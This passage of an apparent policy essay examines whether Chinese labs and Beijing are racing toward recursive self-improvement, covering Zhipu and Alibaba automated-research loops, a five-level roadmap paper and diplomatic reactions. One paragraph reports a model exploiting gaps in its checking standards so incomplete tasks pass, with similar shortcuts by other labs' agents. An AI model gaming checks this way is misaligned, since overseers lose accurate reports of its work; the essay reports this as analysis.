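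Like Anthropic's 52-fold speedup, the tripling depends on how inefficient the starting system was, and the agent had only just built that system from scratch. More importantly, Zhipu also claims that the final cost per token is on a par with that of mainstream Nvidia chips. If this is right, AI can improve software enough to make up for some of the shortcomings of Chinese chips. Export controls would then give Chinese companies another reason to automate this kind of engineering, because they have more to gain from it than companies that can buy the best chips.

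Zhipu acknowledged that its system could not yet design and train the next generation of models on its own, but jacquesthibs reports that the company wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie regards recursive self-improvement as a critical path to artificial general intelligence. Tang also warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

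Alibaba came closer to testing the feedback loop. In a press release of 22 September, Alibaba (2026) described a month of fully automated work in which its model Qwen3.8-Max went through 33 cycles of designing experiments, checking data, running the experiments and diagnosing errors. The model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45, or about 0.15 points per cycle. The average doesn't show whether later cycles brought larger gains than earlier ones, which is what matters most for the economic models. The loop also improved an existing model after its main training run, which is a smaller job than building a successor. Still, most of the American experiments involved fewer consecutive cycles, and scores for each of Alibaba's 33 cycles would be valuable evidence.

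Tencent's chief AI scientist has been less enthusiastic, calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A working researcher featured in 钛媒体's *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分* thinks the talk is partly hype. 陈 (2026) reports in *95后清华助理教授让AI自我进化，不到半年融资4亿* that the industry has not agreed on what the term covers, and that some people see it as an old idea with a label that appeals to investors.

Chen Yongchao, a 27-year-old assistant professor at Tsinghua University, founded the start-up 超衍智能 in June to build models that improve themselves. By September it had raised nearly 400 million yuan, some of it from state funds in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. This is direct evidence that public money is going into recursive self-improvement, but the amount is small. Recursive Superintelligence, a foreign start-up with a similar aim, raised $650 million in May, more than ten times as much. City funds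 also back many kinds of technology company, so their investment may not reflect a national decision.

Chen's first model has 35 billion parameters and generates much of its own training data. It also exploits gaps in the standards used to check its work, so a task that is only 80% complete may pass. Agents at Anthropic and in Epoch AI's experiment found similar shortcuts, which suggests that Chinese laboratories have the same difficulty trusting automated research.

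### The paper on five levels

On 10 September, 35 Chinese researchers, including people from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called "The Last AI Built by Humans". The roadmap describes five levels, based on how much of the improvement process AI controls (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026).

1. AI carries out upgrades that people have designed.
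2. AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI takes over decisions about what the model learns next.
4. AI also decides how the model adapts after its release.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. About three quarters were at the first two levels, and 29 papers (5.9%) were at the fifth, the top level. A small program that rewrites its own search procedure could qualify for the top level without training a large model, so the count does not mean that 29 systems can already build their own successors. The researchers list sustained gains from one generation of models to the next as an unsolved problem.

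The scale measures who makes the decisions, not how fast the system improves, so a system at the fifth level might improve slowly. The top level also differs from full recursive self-improvement because people may still set the objectives, protect the tests from tampering, grant computing resources and veto releases. The researchers expect the fastest progress in programming, where tests give immediate feedback, and slower progress in robotics, science and medicine. Cunningham and colleagues used economic models to predict the same uneven pattern.

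OpenAI's safety policy treats full automation of AI research as a critical threshold, at which the company would halt development until it had defined adequate safeguards. The Chinese roadmap presents it more as a milestone to reach. The Rundown AI cautions that the roadmap reflects its authors' outlook and leaves China's wider tolerance for the risk unclear. The roadmap shows that researchers at leading Chinese institutions take the goal seriously, but not how many chips their employers devote to it.

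### A different race, or the same race with fewer chips

Analysts have explained China's behaviour in two ways. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, think China is competing through efficient models and wide deployment rather than racing to build self-improving AI. Others think Chinese laboratories want self-improving AI as much as American ones do, but that a shortage of compute holds them back.

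Chinese companies' products fit the first view well. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) contrasts cheap Chinese models that anyone can download with closed American ones that cost several times as much to use, sometimes more than ten times as much. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu all released their leading models for download in 2026, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected those models to give them a decisive advantage.

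Companies that trail the leaders have less to lose by publishing, since the leaders already have something better. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth among 189 models. An ambitious company that is short of chips would probably also focus on efficiency. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes the Chinese industry's adaptations to export controls as increasingly durable, so companies may keep them even after the shortage ends. Chen Yongchao names compute and high-quality data as the main bottlenecks for self-improving AI.

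The views differ most on what Chinese companies would do with more chips. If the companies mainly want wider deployment, they would use the extra chips largely to serve customers, and selling China more chips would do little to speed up its AI research. If a lack of compute is holding back their research, they would use some of every shipment to run experiments and automated researchers. The licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 could test these views, but only if the companies disclosed how they divided the new chips between research and customers.

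Evidence from late 2026 makes it difficult to maintain that leading Chinese developers are uninterested in automating AI research. Zhipu and Alibaba have reported working systems, and Zhipu has named a self-training model as its next aim. The case that Beijing itself is racing towards this goal has changed much less. Beijing's main published policy is still AI adoption, and its most prominent statement about an intelligence explosion describes it as a danger.

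Many companies may also want recursive self-improvement without expecting it to decide a contest between countries. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. Alibaba's September announcements fit this description. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, predicted that machines would do a thousand times as much thinking as humanity, but he described intelligence as a commodity, which implies many suppliers. He also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, and a company that expected the outcome to be settled in 2028 would probably have chosen an earlier date.

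So the fourth premise of the argument for racing is partly true. Chinese companies are pursuing the same technical goal, but there is little sign that their government is organising them to reach it first. This distinction may matter less for American strategy than it seems, because Beijing could take control of a company that had automated its research for commercial reasons and gain much the same capability.

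### Beijing's answers to American proposals

Two days after Amodei published his September essay on pacing, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as though it were American policy. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, also rejected AI warnings aimed at China but called for cooperation on global governance.

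Chinese researchers quoted in the state-run *Global Times* focused on the chip restrictions in Amodei's plan and on the interests of his company, Anthropic. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models that anyone can download. Because Amodei combined pacing with export controls, these comments don't show how Beijing would respond to a pacing proposal alone.

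The *Qiushi* article gives a better idea of the cooperation Beijing might accept. 青原 blames "individual countries" for repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls, and argues that the resulting mistrust obstructs work on military AI and joint risk assessment. The article proposes first building trust through practical projects on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. If this reflects the government's position, an agreement to slow AI research would come late in this process, probably too late for a takeoff in 2027 or 2028.

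The two governments have nevertheless agreed on some narrower measures. The first was the incident hotline of September 2026, which relies on voluntary reporting by each side. Trump and Xi then met at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions.

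China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs, so what is known about the guardrails comes mainly from American accounts. A rule about military decisions would leave both countries free to automate AI research as fast as they liked. The talks are not yet evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its own progress.

### Whether talk of a decisive lead makes China race

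American advocates of racing partly assume that China is racing too, and their own words might help cause it to do so. Sullivan and Feldman expect an American breakthrough to prompt China to race, and a public campaign for a permanent American lead could have some of the same effect earlier. The commerce ministry's reaction shows that Beijing pays attention to what American AI companies publish and treats it as a sign of what the United States intends.

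Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen whom Stan also quotes, argued that once people present AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". He was talking about Anthropic, but Beijing could apply the same reasoning to Zhipu or DeepSeek and take closer control of them.

The timing is some evidence of American influence on Chinese companies. Most of their announcements followed Anthropic's June essay, and 澎湃新闻 presented Zhipu's result alongside Anthropic's and OpenAI's as part of a contest between leading laboratories. But Luo Fuli had predicted the trend in March. Chen Yongchao had worked on automated research at Google in 2025 and found the models too weak. He decided to found his company in early 2026, after a new version of Claude proved able to run whole experiments. That advance would have given him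 a reason to start even without any talk of a decisive lead.

The influence on the Chinese government is much harder to trace, because its leaders do not publish their deliberations. Export controls and American rhetoric also arrived together, so even a visible change in Chinese policy would be difficult to attribute to either one. The most useful missing facts are how Chinese companies divide their compute between research and customers, how much of their research is done by AI without close supervision, and whether officials have asked them to speed up.

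Outsiders could see some signs of a state race. Beijing might pool the companies' chips, give AI research priority over AI Plus, or stop developers from publishing their best models. A stop to publishing would be the easiest to notice, because programmers all over the world download Chinese models. But it would be ambiguous, since a company that had caught up with the Americans would also have commercial reasons to stop giving its work away.
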